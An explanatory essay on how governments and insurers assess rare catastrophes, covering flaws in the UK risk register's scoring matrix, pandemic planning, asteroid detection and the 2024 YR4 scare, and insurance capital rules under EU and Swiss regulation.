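A pandemic scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and a likelihood score of 4 means a 5–25% chance over five years. If each year is independent and has the same probability p, the chance of at least one pandemic in five years is 1 − (1 − p)^5. The 5–25% range therefore corresponds to a yearly probability of about 1% to 5.6%, or one pandemic every 18 to 98 years on average.

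In the version of this entry's scenario that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, half the population falls ill. Of those who fall ill, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die, or about 1.34 million hospital patients and 840,000 deaths. At the register's likelihood, the scenario implies between 8,600 and 47,000 expected deaths a year.

Those figures may be too high, because the likelihood seems to cover a broader range of pandemics than the scenario describes. The scenario's 840,000 deaths are about 1.25% of the UK population. In Madhav and colleagues' model, a pandemic that kills a similar share of the world's population has a yearly chance of about 0.6%, or 3% over five years, which would score 3 instead of 4. The comparison is rough, since their model includes control measures and the British scenario assumes that none succeed.

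The bottom threshold on the likelihood scale is 0.2% over five years, or about 0.04% (1 in 2,500) a year. Every event rarer than that gets the lowest score, 1. A Dutch dike with a 1-in-3,000 yearly chance of failing would get the same score as one with a 1-in-100,000 chance. The earlier method generally left out events below 1 in 100,000 a year, although the same document elsewhere gives this threshold as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million.

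The impact scale has a similar limit at the top. On deaths alone, a disaster that killed 1,100 people would score the same as a pandemic that killed 840,000. The top likelihood band also covers both events that happen every year and events that happen about once in 17 years, so the register distinguishes among very frequent events no better than among very rare ones.

### How a risk matrix can misrank hazards

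The register plots the two scores on a grid, or risk matrix. Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that such grids can rate the smaller of two risks higher. In one of his examples, likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and the grid divides each scale at 0.5. A hazard rates low if both values are below 0.5 and medium if only one is above it.

Suppose a hazard's likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, so that more severe hazards are less likely. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is rated medium, with an expected loss of 0.09. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low, with an expected loss of 0.14. Under this assumption, every medium hazard has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so a budget holder would do better choosing at random than following the ratings.

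Three invented hazards show how the same thing can happen with the British scales, using deaths as the only measure of impact.

| Hazard | Chance over five years | Deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 6% | 1,100 | 4 | 5 | 66 |
| Dam failure | 4% | 40,000 | 3 | 5 | 1,600 |
| Extreme pandemic | 0.1% | 10 million | 1 | 5 | 10,000 |

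All three have the top impact score, so only likelihood separates them. The matrix puts the explosion first and the pandemic last, which is the reverse of their order by expected deaths.

Errors are much smaller in the middle of the matrix, where each step up either scale multiplies the likelihood or the deaths by about five. If a reader ranks hazards by adding their two scores, a hazard with a total one point higher than another's could still have as little as a fifth of the expected deaths, but one with a total two points higher would almost never have fewer. Errors have no such limit in the top impact band or the bottom likelihood band, because neither has an outer boundary. The rarest catastrophes fall into both bands, so the matrix is least reliable for them.

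Grouping risks adds another distortion. The government combines some of its most sensitive risks and plots each group at the average of its members' scores. If one attack scores 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood, and another scores 1 for impact and 5 for likelihood, the group appears at 3 on both scales, even though neither attack scores 3 on either.

Individual scores can also change a lot. The 2025 matrix placed water infrastructure failure in the lowest impact row, but the 2026 edition gives it the highest impact score because further analysis indicated much larger effects on essential services.

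The government can reply that the register is mainly for emergency planning, which prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power. A hospital planner needs to know how many patients might arrive and has little use for an expected annual loss. But the government also tells businesses and emergency planners that the standard scales let them "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions". Cox's proof is a strong objection to that use of the matrix.

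### Planning for the wrong pandemic

Choosing the wrong scenario can do more damage than scoring the right one badly. Before COVID-19, British pandemic planning centred on influenza. An earlier internal assessment, also published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, has a worst case in which half the population shows symptoms and up to 750,000 people die. For other new infections, the 2017 register allowed for only several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths.

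The Inquiry's first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised officials for relying too heavily on the influenza scenario and for planning to cope with a disease instead of preventing its spread. It also found that they had paid too little attention to long-term risks, to how risks combine and to the link between risk assessments and plans. It recommended that the UK's governments assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single worst cases, and consider how long-term and short-term risks interact.

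In the 2025 register, the UK government defends part of the earlier approach, arguing that any new respiratory disease would probably spread quickly and have few immediate countermeasures, so a plan for influenza would overlap with plans for other diseases. This is a reasonable defence of plans for hospital beds and staff absences, but a weaker one for containment plans. Coronaviruses usually take longer than influenza to pass from one person to the next, which gives contact tracing a better chance.

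The government also says it has learned from COVID-19. It now uses several, more varied scenarios where appropriate and updates individual risks as evidence changes, without waiting for a full reassessment. The pandemic scenario no longer assumes influenza or a particular route of transmission. However, the 2025 matrix has three entries for flooding and four for animal diseases but only one for pandemics. The 2026 matrix still has only one pandemic entry.

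The worst case also still assumes that nothing slows the disease. The Cabinet Office, which is responsible for the register, describes the scenario as an unmitigated pandemic that takes no account of behaviour change or successful government measures. This is a useful baseline, but to show how many lives an early response would save, officials would need to compare it with a second scenario in which containment works.

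### Why chronic risks have a separate list

Officials once scored chronic risks on the same matrix as emergencies. The method that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published gives modern slavery and child sexual abuse as possible examples of chronic risks. Officials had to describe each scenario as an increase or decrease over a set period to fit such risks into the matrix.

This put both kinds of risk on one scale, but it counted only the change. Hazard A in the earlier example, which kills 1,000 people every year, would have shown no increase. If its yearly toll rose to 1,050, the scenario would cover only the 50 extra deaths. A large, stable harm could therefore score lower than a small one that was growing.

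Chronic risks last appeared in the 2020 register. The government gives three reasons for moving them:

- Emergency planners find a register of acute risks easier to use.
- Chronic risks usually need long-term policy changes, not an emergency response.
- Because chronic risks are systemic and enduring, traditional assessments of probability and impact are "less effective".

The first two reasons are sound, because a fire service needs a list of emergencies and can do little about a shortage of skilled workers. The third is weaker. A harm that is already happening does not need a probability, but analysts can still estimate how large it is and how it might change. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates the harm from hundreds of diseases and injuries every year. Long-term effects are hard to forecast, but officials score the risk of another pandemic even though that is also hard to forecast.

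The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, from July 2025, identifies 26 chronic risks, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance, disinformation and fraud. It has entries for only 25 because the government is still reviewing its analysis of end-to-end encryption. The researchers gathered evidence on each risk and tested it with academics and officials. They then used existing government scenarios and workshops to consider possible futures. Finally, they mapped how chronic and acute risks might affect one another.

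Each entry covers current evidence, vulnerabilities, possible responses, short-term trends and longer-term uncertainties. The government also suggests that organisations run an exercise in which a group chooses several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes scenarios that combine them. The group then considers the consequences over 20 years or more and selects its three most important responses. In one suggested scenario, AI helps criminals design ransomware while a skills shortage prevents firms from hiring enough people to defend themselves.

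Such an exercise can reveal a dependency that an organisation had overlooked. But it does not measure the size of any risk, so two groups could use the same material to reach opposite priorities, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

The division between acute and chronic also differs from the one between rare catastrophes and frequent moderate harms. Storms and heatwaves are acute risks, although they happen often. Animal disease is on both lists, because an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease counts as acute and the continuing threat counts as chronic. Hazard B from the earlier example has about a 0.5% chance of occurring over five years, so it would go in the register with a likelihood score of 2 and an impact score of 5. Hazard A has the same expected deaths, but it would be a chronic risk at most and would have no score.

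The one formal connection between the lists is that, according to the UK government, chronic risks can make acute risks more likely and more serious, as well as causing their own harms. Climate change makes severe weather more likely, for example, and antimicrobial resistance could increase deaths from secondary infections in a pandemic. In *Climate Change*, a written answer to Parliament, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2025) says that officials consider such trends when they review the register. For the 2026 edition, the departments responsible for each acute risk had to provide evidence of how chronic risks affect it.

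This brings some of the harm from chronic risks into the scores, but only the part that occurs through emergencies. Because the likelihood bands are wide, the scores also miss some increases in that part. If climate change raised the five-year chance of a severe flood from 4% to 6%, the flood's likelihood score would rise from 3 to 4, but a further fourfold rise, from 6% to 24%, would not change the score.

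### Where AI appears

The government classifies the impact of AI as a chronic risk. The BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK* reported that in 2023 the register's warnings about AI concerned misinformation and lost economic competitiveness. The AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers much more, including biased decisions, job losses, fraud, child sexual abuse material, inequality and the concentration of power in a few technology companies.

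The same entry links AI to acute risks, because attackers could use it to carry out more sophisticated cyber attacks and advanced models might help people design biological weapons. Most systemic AI harms and some catastrophic misuse therefore fall under one unscored heading. The potential damage from misuse can still affect scores in the register's entries for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, whereas bias and job loss can affect scores only if they contribute to an emergency.

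Misalignment is harder to find in either publication. The AI entry does not mention loss of human control over AI systems. Answering a February 2026 parliamentary question about whether the next register would include such scenarios, Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not commit to adding them. He said that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk, and that a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology included loss-of-control scenarios.

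The July 2026 edition added seven risks, according to Defence Online (2026). The UK government's guide describes additions including a cyber attack on water infrastructure, a failure of widely used digital systems and interference in democracy. None of the additions it describes is a loss-of-control scenario. The guide still lists AI as a chronic risk and discusses its effect on cyber attacks. Defence Online also reports that AI is making these attacks more sophisticated and more common.

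A sudden loss of control over an AI system could meet the government's definition of an acute risk, since it might be a discrete event that required an emergency response, but it may be harder to find enough evidence to assess it. Under the earlier method, officials could leave out a risk because its probability was too low, because a more likely risk had similar consequences, or because they had too little evidence to assess it. An omission could therefore mean that officials considered a risk very unlikely, or that they did not know how likely it was. The government has not said publicly whether it left out loss of control for any of these reasons.

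## Asteroid detection as a response to a very rare catastrophe

Asteroids more than 1 kilometre wide hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, so rarely that the UK's earlier method for scoring emergencies would probably have left them out. No asteroid is confirmed to have killed large numbers of people in recorded history. NASA has nevertheless paid for telescope surveys to look for dangerous asteroids, and in January 2025 an international network of observatories warned the United Nations about a possible impact.

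The scientists who argued for these surveys based their case on expected deaths and cost. A large impact is extremely unlikely in any given year, but it could kill so many people that the average yearly death toll is similar to that of familiar natural disasters. The astronomers Sagan and Ostro, writing when the first large survey was still a proposal, thought the hazard was well worth assessing because doing so was cheap compared with many other things societies do.

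### Combining frequency with damage

In *The Impact Hazard*, Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993) multiplied the frequency of impacts of each size by the deaths an average impact of that size would cause. The frequencies come mainly from craters on the Moon, which record about 3 billion years of impacts.

Rocky asteroids less than about 50 metres wide usually break up too high in the atmosphere to do much harm. For larger ones, Morrison and colleagues based the damage on the Tunguska explosion, which flattened Siberian forest in 1908. They assumed that a similar blast would kill everyone in the area where it could fell trees. With 0.2 people per hectare, an explosion equal to Y megatons of TNT kills on average:

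N = 2,000 × Y^(2/3)

A Tunguska-sized explosion would kill about 14,000 people on average, although most such explosions would happen over uninhabited areas and kill almost nobody. They occur every few centuries, so they average tens of deaths a year.

A much larger impact would throw enough dust into the stratosphere to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Morrison and colleagues defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than a quarter of humanity, and put the threshold at about 500,000 megatons, the energy of an asteroid a little over 1.5 kilometres wide. If 1.5 billion people die once every 500,000 years, the average is 3,000 deaths a year. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs would kill nearly everyone, but such impacts happen only once every 100 million years, so they add only about 50 deaths a year.

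Chapman and Morrison made the same argument in a 1994 paper. *Impact lethality and risks in today's world* reports that they found the average yearly toll from asteroid impacts to be similar to that of floods or earthquakes.

NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) repeated the calculation for 26 size ranges. For all asteroids, discovered or not, it gives 61 expected deaths a year from blasts on land and 1,011 from climate effects. Another 182 people a year would be in the path of a tsunami, though perhaps a tenth of them would die. If so, climate effects account for more than 90% of expected deaths.

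Grant Stokes, who had chaired the 2003 team, also worked on the next estimate, *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization* (Stokes, Barbee and colleagues, 2017), which put the total at about 2,500 casualties a year. It attributed about 92% of the total to asteroids wider than 1 kilometre, including about 70% of the total to those between 1 and 2 kilometres. Larger asteroids contribute less because they are much rarer and no impact can kill more people than are alive. The average therefore depends less on the most extreme events than the pandemic averages do.

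The teams disagreed much more about damage than about frequency. They estimated similar numbers of asteroids wider than 1 kilometre, about 1,100 in 2003 and 934 in 2017. But the estimated yearly toll from climate effects rose from 1,011 to 2,435, partly because the later team allowed for unusually dense and fast asteroids. The tsunami estimate fell from 182 people affected to 3 casualties. Nobody has observed a kilometre-wide asteroid hitting the Earth, so estimates of the share of humanity that would die rely largely on expert judgement. For climate effects alone, the 2003 estimates range from 322 to 3,065 deaths a year.

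### How finding an asteroid lowers the estimate

Suppose 1,000 large asteroids could hit the Earth, and together they have a 1-in-500,000 chance of doing so each year. Before anyone has found them, each accounts for a thousandth of that risk. When astronomers find one, they track it to compute its orbit and check whether it could hit the Earth over the next century. It almost always misses, so they can stop counting it as a threat for that period. If they clear 900 asteroids this way, the yearly chance of an impact from the remaining 100 is 1 in 5 million.

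NASA used this reasoning to estimate the risk that would remain in 2008, after five more years of searching. The table shows five of NASA's asteroid size ranges, with only blast deaths included for the two smallest and only climate deaths for the other three.

| Typical width | Average time between impacts | Deaths per impact | Deaths a year, all asteroids | Share not yet found in 2008 | Deaths a year, asteroids not yet found |
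|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 1,600 years | 11,000 | 7 | 100% | 7 |
| 160 m | 14,000 years | 58,000 | 4 | 98% | 4 |
| 1.6 km | 3.3 million years | 600 million | 185 | 25% | 45 |
| 2.5 km | 9.7 million years | 1.8 billion | 187 | 5% | 9 |
| 5 km | 50 million years | 3.6 billion | 73 | 0% | 0 |

Large asteroids are brighter and easier to find, so searches removed most of the risk from the deadliest impacts first. Across all sizes, estimated deaths from climate effects fell from 1,011 a year to 88. The total, including people affected by tsunamis, fell from about 1,250 a year to about 300, with a range of 81 to 1,105. Using the newer damage estimates, Stokes and colleagues projected a fall from about 2,500 casualties a year to about 180 by 2023.

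Averages don't fully show this change. According to Stokes and colleagues, the surveys barely change the yearly chance of an impact with at least 10,000 casualties, but completing the next generation of surveys would make one with at least a million casualties roughly 100 times less likely.

A survey does not change any asteroid's path, so the expected number of deaths, averaged over everything the survey might find, stays the same until somebody acts on the results. The estimated risk would rise enormously, however, if one of the 1,000 asteroids in the example were found to be on a collision course. A survey saves lives only if it finds such an asteroid early enough for people to deflect it or evacuate the area. If it finds none, which is far more likely, governments learn that they do not need to prepare for one. Stokes and colleagues (2003) often wrote of "eliminating" risk, but they usually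 specified "uncharacterized" risk and noted that a catalogue does not remove the hazard itself.

Astronomers can also estimate how many asteroids they have missed, for example by checking how many of the asteroids a telescope detects are already in the catalogue. If 90 out of 100 asteroids of a given size are, the catalogue is about 90% complete for that size, provided that the known asteroids are no easier to see than the others. At the end of 1992, astronomers had found fewer than 10% of 1-kilometre asteroids. By 2003 they had found about 60% of the estimated 1,000 to 1,200 large ones, according to Universe Today, and NASA aimed to find 90% by the end of 2008.

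The 2003 team recommended extending the search to 90% of potentially hazardous asteroids wider than 140 metres, at a cost of $236 million to $397 million. By 2017 the estimate had risen to between $750 million and $2 billion for a search lasting 9 to 25 years, or about $30 million to $220 million a year, depending on the system and its speed. Stokes and colleagues estimate that there are about 25,000 near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide and conclude that finding enough of them requires a space telescope.

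They value the risk remaining in 2023 at $757 million a year and expect the new search to reduce it from 180 casualties a year to fewer than 80. If the value falls in proportion, the reduction is worth about $420 million a year, and a completed catalogue would repay its cost in two to five years. These figures assume that every warning prevents a disaster. If people could use the warnings to prevent only a quarter of the harm, repayment would take 7 to 19 years. The search would probably still be worth its cost, though by a much smaller margin.

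### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile first observed the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, according to *2024 YR4* (2026) by the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), whose members include observatories and space institutions in 28 countries. Astronomy's *Asteroid 2024 YR4’s odds of hitting Earth in 2032* (2025) puts its width at 40 to 90 metres and its impact energy at 7.7 megatons, enough to devastate a city but far too little to affect the climate.

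| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN notifies the UN |
| 7 February | 2.3% | Observations continue |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Observations continue |
| 19 February | 1.5% | Observations continue |
| 20 February | 0.28% | Observations continue |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN gives the all-clear |

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) notifies the UN when the chance of an impact exceeds 1%. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave a possible impact zone that included the eastern Pacific, northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa. The asteroid was the first to meet the reporting criteria since the UN adopted a resolution on the subject in 2015, according to Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids*. The UN's space office then notified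 every member state.

A week later the network agreed when it would notify the UN again. The meeting summary, IAWN (2025), lists three conditions:

- The chance rises above 10%, the agreed level for planning on the ground.
- It falls below 1%.
- It is still above 1% when the asteroid fades from view, around April 2025.

A separate group of space agencies would plan any mission to the asteroid. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) explained that if the chance of impact stayed above 1%, this group would make recommendations to the UN and might start comparing spacecraft options. These thresholds let governments delay expensive decisions while astronomers collected more data.

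NASA put the chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting the Earth as high as 3.1%, the highest impact probability it had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger (*Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, 2025). ESA (2025) calculated a peak of 2.8% and said the rise was an expected result of better data. A simplified example shows why. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross somewhere on a line 980,000 kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide, is on that line, so the chance of an impact is 1.3%. If new observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. If the next observations leave a line that misses the Earth, the chance falls to zero.

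The later collapse does not show that the 3.1% estimate was wrong. If 100 asteroids each reached that figure, about 97 would miss. A rising probability also does not imply a further rise, because an estimate that already uses all the available data should, on average, neither rise nor fall as new data arrive.

Expected casualties were also low, even when the estimated probability of impact peaked at 3.1%. In simulations by Stokes and colleagues, a 60-metre asteroid hitting a random place on Earth causes about 560 casualties on average, which gives about 17 expected casualties at that probability. The true figure could have been several times higher, because the asteroid might have been larger and its possible impact zone included populated areas.

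When the asteroid then faded from view, it had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. Astronomers generally expected not to see it again until 2028, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026). But a team identified two brief opportunities to observe it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. By 5 March, NASA and ESA had ruled out an impact, and they now expect the asteroid to pass more than 20,000 kilometres from the Moon.

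If the asteroid had faded from view in spring 2025 while it still had a 3% chance of hitting the Earth, governments might have had to choose between starting work on a spacecraft and waiting until 2028, only four years before the possible impact.

### Why observation works so well for asteroids

Astronomers know the laws that govern an asteroid's motion well enough to predict its position years or decades ahead, and observing an asteroid does not change its course. Astronomers can also count asteroids and estimate how many they have missed, and large ones do not appear or disappear within a human lifetime. Telescopes cost little compared with the damage an impact could cause.

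Other rare hazards meet only some of these conditions. Laboratories can study known viruses cheaply, but the virus that causes the next pandemic may not exist yet, so checking today's viruses cannot rule out a pandemic over the next century. Geologists can map earthquake faults but cannot compute when one will rupture. People planning an attack can hide or change their plans when they learn that someone is watching. For such hazards, a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence of safety than it is for asteroids, and should lower the estimated risk by less.

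Comets from the outer solar system obey the same physics as asteroids but are harder to catalogue, because many spend most of their time too far away to see. Astronomers may have only months of warning before one reaches the Earth. NASA estimated that these comets cause about 10 expected deaths a year, around 1% of the total before any surveys. If the next surveys reduce the remaining risk from asteroids to 80 casualties a year and the risk from comets stays the same, comets would account for about 11% of what is left.

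## How insurers price and hold capital for rare large losses

An insurer that covers hurricane damage must have the money to pay claims in the year a hurricane comes, and keeping that money available can cost far more than the claims it pays in an average year. It may therefore charge more to cover a rare catastrophe than a frequent harm with a much larger expected annual loss. Asteroid surveys require no such reserve, because governments fund them from yearly budgets and nobody has promised to compensate the victims of an impact.

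### Why the average claim does not set the price

Suppose an insurer sells 100,000 small policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 claim. The claims are independent, so they total about $100 million every year and exceed $108 million only about once in 200 years. The insurer also covers one large hazard with a 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion loss. That loss averages $20 million a year, a fifth of the average for the small policies.

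Premiums equal to the average claims would be enough in the long run, but the $2 billion could fall due in the first year. The insurer needs investors who will leave money with it and accept that they may lose it. Suppose they want 8% a year on top of what the money earns in safe investments. The small policies need about $10 million of capital, which costs $0.8 million a year. For the large hazard, premiums supply the average $20 million and investors must supply the other $1.98 billion, at a cost of about $158 million a year. Leaving out staff and other expenses, the insurer has to charge about $101 million for the frequent claims and $178 million for the rare one. (The investors' 8% arrives with the premium and could also help pay a claim. Allowing for that lowers the $178 million to about $167 million.)

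The rare loss costs an insurer more to cover whenever the cost of capital is above about 4%. Swiss rules use a 6% rate to value an insurer's obligations, according to the IMF's *Technical Note on Insurance Regulation and Supervision* (2025). At that rate, covering the rare loss would cost about $139 million.

Diversification lowers the price. Suppose the insurer covers ten such independent hazards, perhaps earthquakes in ten regions far apart. Average claims rise to $200 million a year. With $4 billion, the insurer could pay for two disasters in the same year and would run short only about once in 8,800 years. Investors would have to supply $3.8 billion of that, or $380 million per hazard. Each hazard would then cost about $50 million a year to cover.

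An insurer that operates in only one region can get some of this benefit by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Reinsurers usually sell it in layers. The insurer might keep the first $200 million of a loss, then buy one contract for the part between $200 million and $1 billion and another for the part between $1 billion and $2 billion. If the reinsurers hold as much capital per dollar of cover as the ten-hazard pool does, the total cost falls to about $63 million. EIOPA sets out EU rules that let an insurer count reinsurance when it calculates its capital, provided it allows for the chance that the reinsurer cannot pay.

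| Cover (in $ millions a year, except capital) | Average claims | Capital | Cost of capital | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 small policies | 100 | 10 | 1 | 101 |
| Rare loss, held alone | 20 | 1,980 | 158 | 178 |
| Rare loss, one of ten independent hazards | 20 | 380 | 30 | 50 |
| Rare loss, mostly reinsured | 20 | 540 | 43 | 63 |

The rare loss has the same probability and size throughout the table, but covering it costs nearly twice as much as covering the frequent claims when it is held alone, and half as much when it is pooled. The price of cover depends on who else shares the risk, so it is an unreliable guide to how bad the hazard is.

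American nuclear plants show how far sharing capital can reduce the price of insurance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that a site with one reactor pays an average of about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of liability cover. Holding $500 million of capital for that site alone would cost $40 million a year at 8%, so the insurers in the nuclear pool must be backing the policy mostly with capital that also supports other business.

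### Hurricane Andrew and catastrophe models

Before the 1990s most insurers estimated hurricane risk from their own past losses. Hurricane Andrew came ashore near Homestead, Florida, on 24 August 1992 and caused about $26.5 billion of damage, of which insurers owed $15.5 billion, according to *Viewpoint* (2026), an Insurance Journal article by a catastrophe modeller.

Sources differ on how many insurers failed. Insurance Journal cites at least 11 from official sources and at least 16 from the Insurance Information Institute, whose count covers 1992 and 1993. PropertyCasualty360 (2012) reports an earlier count of eight by the institute's Florida representative, who listed separately the subsidiaries that needed money from a parent company to pay claims. The failures left nearly 25,000 claims worth $500 million unpaid, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2007). That is about 3% of the insured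 loss. Most of the industry could pay, but the failed companies could not provide the protection their customers had bought.

One insurance executive thought his agents were doing an excellent job because premium income was high. His company then paid out more than it had made in the previous 20 years. As with the river town's flood records, 20 years can easily pass without a large loss, and the premiums collected in that time look like profit.

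Karen Clark had founded Applied Insurance Research (AIR) in 1987 to estimate such losses by simulation. It later became AIR Worldwide, the firm whose influenza model Fan and colleagues used. A hurricane model of this type has four steps:

1. Simulate many thousands of possible years of storms, using the records and physics of past ones.
2. Calculate the wind speed at each insured building.
3. Estimate the damage from the building's construction and use.
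4. Apply the limits and deductibles in each policy, and add up what the insurer must pay.

In a run of 10,000 simulated years, the average yearly payment is the expected annual loss, and the 100th-largest yearly payment is roughly the 1-in-100-year loss. An insurer can use the average to set premiums and the largest losses to decide how much capital to hold.

Within hours of Hurricane Andrew's landfall, AIR estimated that insured losses could exceed $13 billion, while early industry projections were around $5 billion. The final figure was $15.5 billion, and insurers who had seen little reason to pay for models began to buy them. The result supported AIR's estimate of the damage from a storm of known strength on a known track, but a single storm is very weak evidence about how often such storms occur.

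Three months after Hurricane Andrew, Clark (1992) objected in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that people were treating it as a freak storm. She argued that it was far from the worst possible case and that the damage should not have surprised anyone. Andrew had crossed the coast about 20 miles south of downtown Miami.

A repeat of Hurricane Andrew on the same track would now cost insurers much more, because Florida's population has grown by about 72% and building costs have risen. Insurance Journal reports estimates of $70 billion from Karen Clark & Company and about $100 billion from two other modelling firms, RMS and Verisk. A direct hit on Miami would cost more than $200 billion. The higher estimate for a repeat of Andrew is over 40% above the lower one, although the firms agree on the storm. Part of the problem is that insurers often give the models out-of-date property values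 and put buildings in the wrong construction class.

Andrew also changed who pays for hurricanes. Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022) reports that eight well-funded reinsurers opened in Bermuda and that new contracts made policyholders bear much more of each loss. In 1993 Florida set up a state fund that reimburses insurers for part of their hurricane losses. By 2017 it had $17.6 billion available, slightly more than Andrew's total insured loss in 1992 dollars, according to Insurance Journal's *25 Years Later* (2017).

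### How European and Swiss rules treat a 1-in-250-year loss

Regulators decide how unlikely a loss must be before an insurer no longer has to hold capital against it. The EU rule, Solvency II, sets the requirement at the 99.5% value at risk, the loss an insurer would expect to exceed in only one year in 200. For policies already sold, the requirement covers only unexpected losses.

Switzerland uses expected shortfall instead. Its regulator, FINMA, applies the Swiss Solvency Test, which dates from 2006 and became binding on all Swiss insurers in 2011. FINMA's *Swiss Solvency Test (SST)* (2016) set the confidence level at 99% unless the regulator announced another, so insurers had to calculate their average result in the worst 1% of years. FINMA's definition averages over all of those years, including any in which the loss does not happen, so it avoids the ambiguity in the Basel Committee's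 description of expected shortfall. FINMA (2024) moved the test's technical provisions into an ordinance, effective September 2024.

For many insurers, the EU and Swiss measures give almost the same answer. If yearly results follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the 99.5% value at risk is 2.58 standard deviations from the average and the 99% expected shortfall is 2.67, about 3% more. The gap can be far larger for an insurer with a single rare exposure, as this example of a $2 billion loss shows.

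| Yearly chance of a $2 billion loss | 99.5% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 1 in 150 | $2 billion | $1.33 billion |
| 1 in 250 | 0 | $800 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | $200 million |

A 1-in-250 chance is 0.4%, which is less than the worst 0.5% of years that the EU measure leaves out. Under that measure, an insurer with no other risks would therefore need no capital for a loss that would ruin it. The Swiss measure averages losses over the worst 1% of years. The loss happens in two fifths of those years, so the insurer would need $800 million in capital.

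Even the Swiss amount would leave this insurer $1.2 billion short if the loss occurred. But the Swiss measure does require the insurer to hold some capital against the exposure, and the amount falls gradually as the loss becomes less likely. Value at risk instead drops from $2 billion to zero at a yearly chance of 0.5%, so a small change in a modeller's estimate, from 1 in 190 to 1 in 210, could remove the whole requirement. Value at risk is sometimes the stricter measure, though, and requires more capital than the Swiss measure for a 1-in-150-year loss.

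The result of zero depends on the insurer holding no other risks. Grouping risks changes the result, as it did for the ten pathogens in the earlier example. Two independent 1-in-250 exposures in one company have a combined value at risk of $2 billion. EU supervisors apply the test to a company's total risks, so a large insurer with many exposures is unlikely to escape the requirement entirely. A small company that concentrates on one hazard is more likely to escape it.

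According to the IMF, the EU has treated the Swiss rules as equivalent to its own since January 2016. That is reasonable if both protect the customers of ordinary insurers about equally well. But it also means that regulators can accept two measures as equivalent even when a particular catastrophe counts for nothing under one and $800 million under the other.

Both measures need a probability for every loss. The EU rule covers all "quantifiable risks", so a hazard whose probability nobody can estimate has no obvious place in the calculation. If an insurer's own model of market losses lacks an important economic scenario, FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, can ask the insurer to add one, but someone still has to decide how likely that scenario is.

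### Thunderstorms, wildfires and floods

The insurers that failed after Hurricane Andrew had underestimated a rare disaster, but in recent years most insured losses have come from more frequent ones. Insurers call earthquakes, tropical cyclones and European winter storms *primary perils*. Swiss Re (2026) classes the rest as *secondary perils*, including wildfires, floods, droughts and severe convective storms (thunderstorms with hail, tornadoes or damaging winds).

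Swiss Re estimated that natural disasters caused $107 billion in insured losses in 2025, including $51 billion from severe convective storms and $40 billion from the Los Angeles wildfires in January (Insurance Journal, 2026). Secondary perils, which include both, accounted for a record 92% of the total. Munich Re, another large reinsurer, found a similar share in its own data, attributing $98 billion of $108 billion in losses to these perils (Claims Journal, *Munich Re*, 2026).

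Most of the rise in secondary perils' share of insured losses, from an average of 56% in 2015–2024 to 92% in 2025, came from a quiet year for hurricanes and earthquakes. Carbon Brief's *How wildfires and storms drove insurance losses in 2025 in three charts* gives the 56% average. Insured losses in that decade averaged $127 billion a year, which implies about $71 billion from secondary perils and $56 billion from primary ones. In 2025 secondary perils cost about $98 billion and primary perils only about $9 billion. If primary perils had cost their usual $56 billion, the secondary share would have been about 64%.

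A single large disaster could reverse the ranking. Claims Journal's *Swiss Re Says Wildfires, Storms, Floods Account for 92% of Global Insured* (2026) reports a modelled peak scenario in which insured losses reach about $320 billion in 2026. If secondary perils cost $98 billion again in such a year, they would account for only 31% of insured losses.

The growth in secondary losses is still a serious problem for insurers, partly because of how reinsurance works. Suppose an insurer's reinsurance contract covers only the part of each event's losses above $200 million. If a hurricane costs $1.2 billion, the insurer pays $200 million. Eight hailstorms that cost $150 million each also add up to $1.2 billion, but the insurer pays all of it because no single storm costs more than $200 million. If the insurer had priced its policies for five such storms, it would be $450 million short.

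Past losses are also a poor basis for premiums when losses are rising. Swiss Re estimates that insured wildfire losses grow by 12% a year. At that rate, a premium equal to the average loss of the previous ten years would cover only about 57% of the next year's expected loss. An insurer that priced this way would lose money in most years instead of failing suddenly, and it could correct its prices sooner than one that had misjudged the risk of a 1-in-100-year hurricane.

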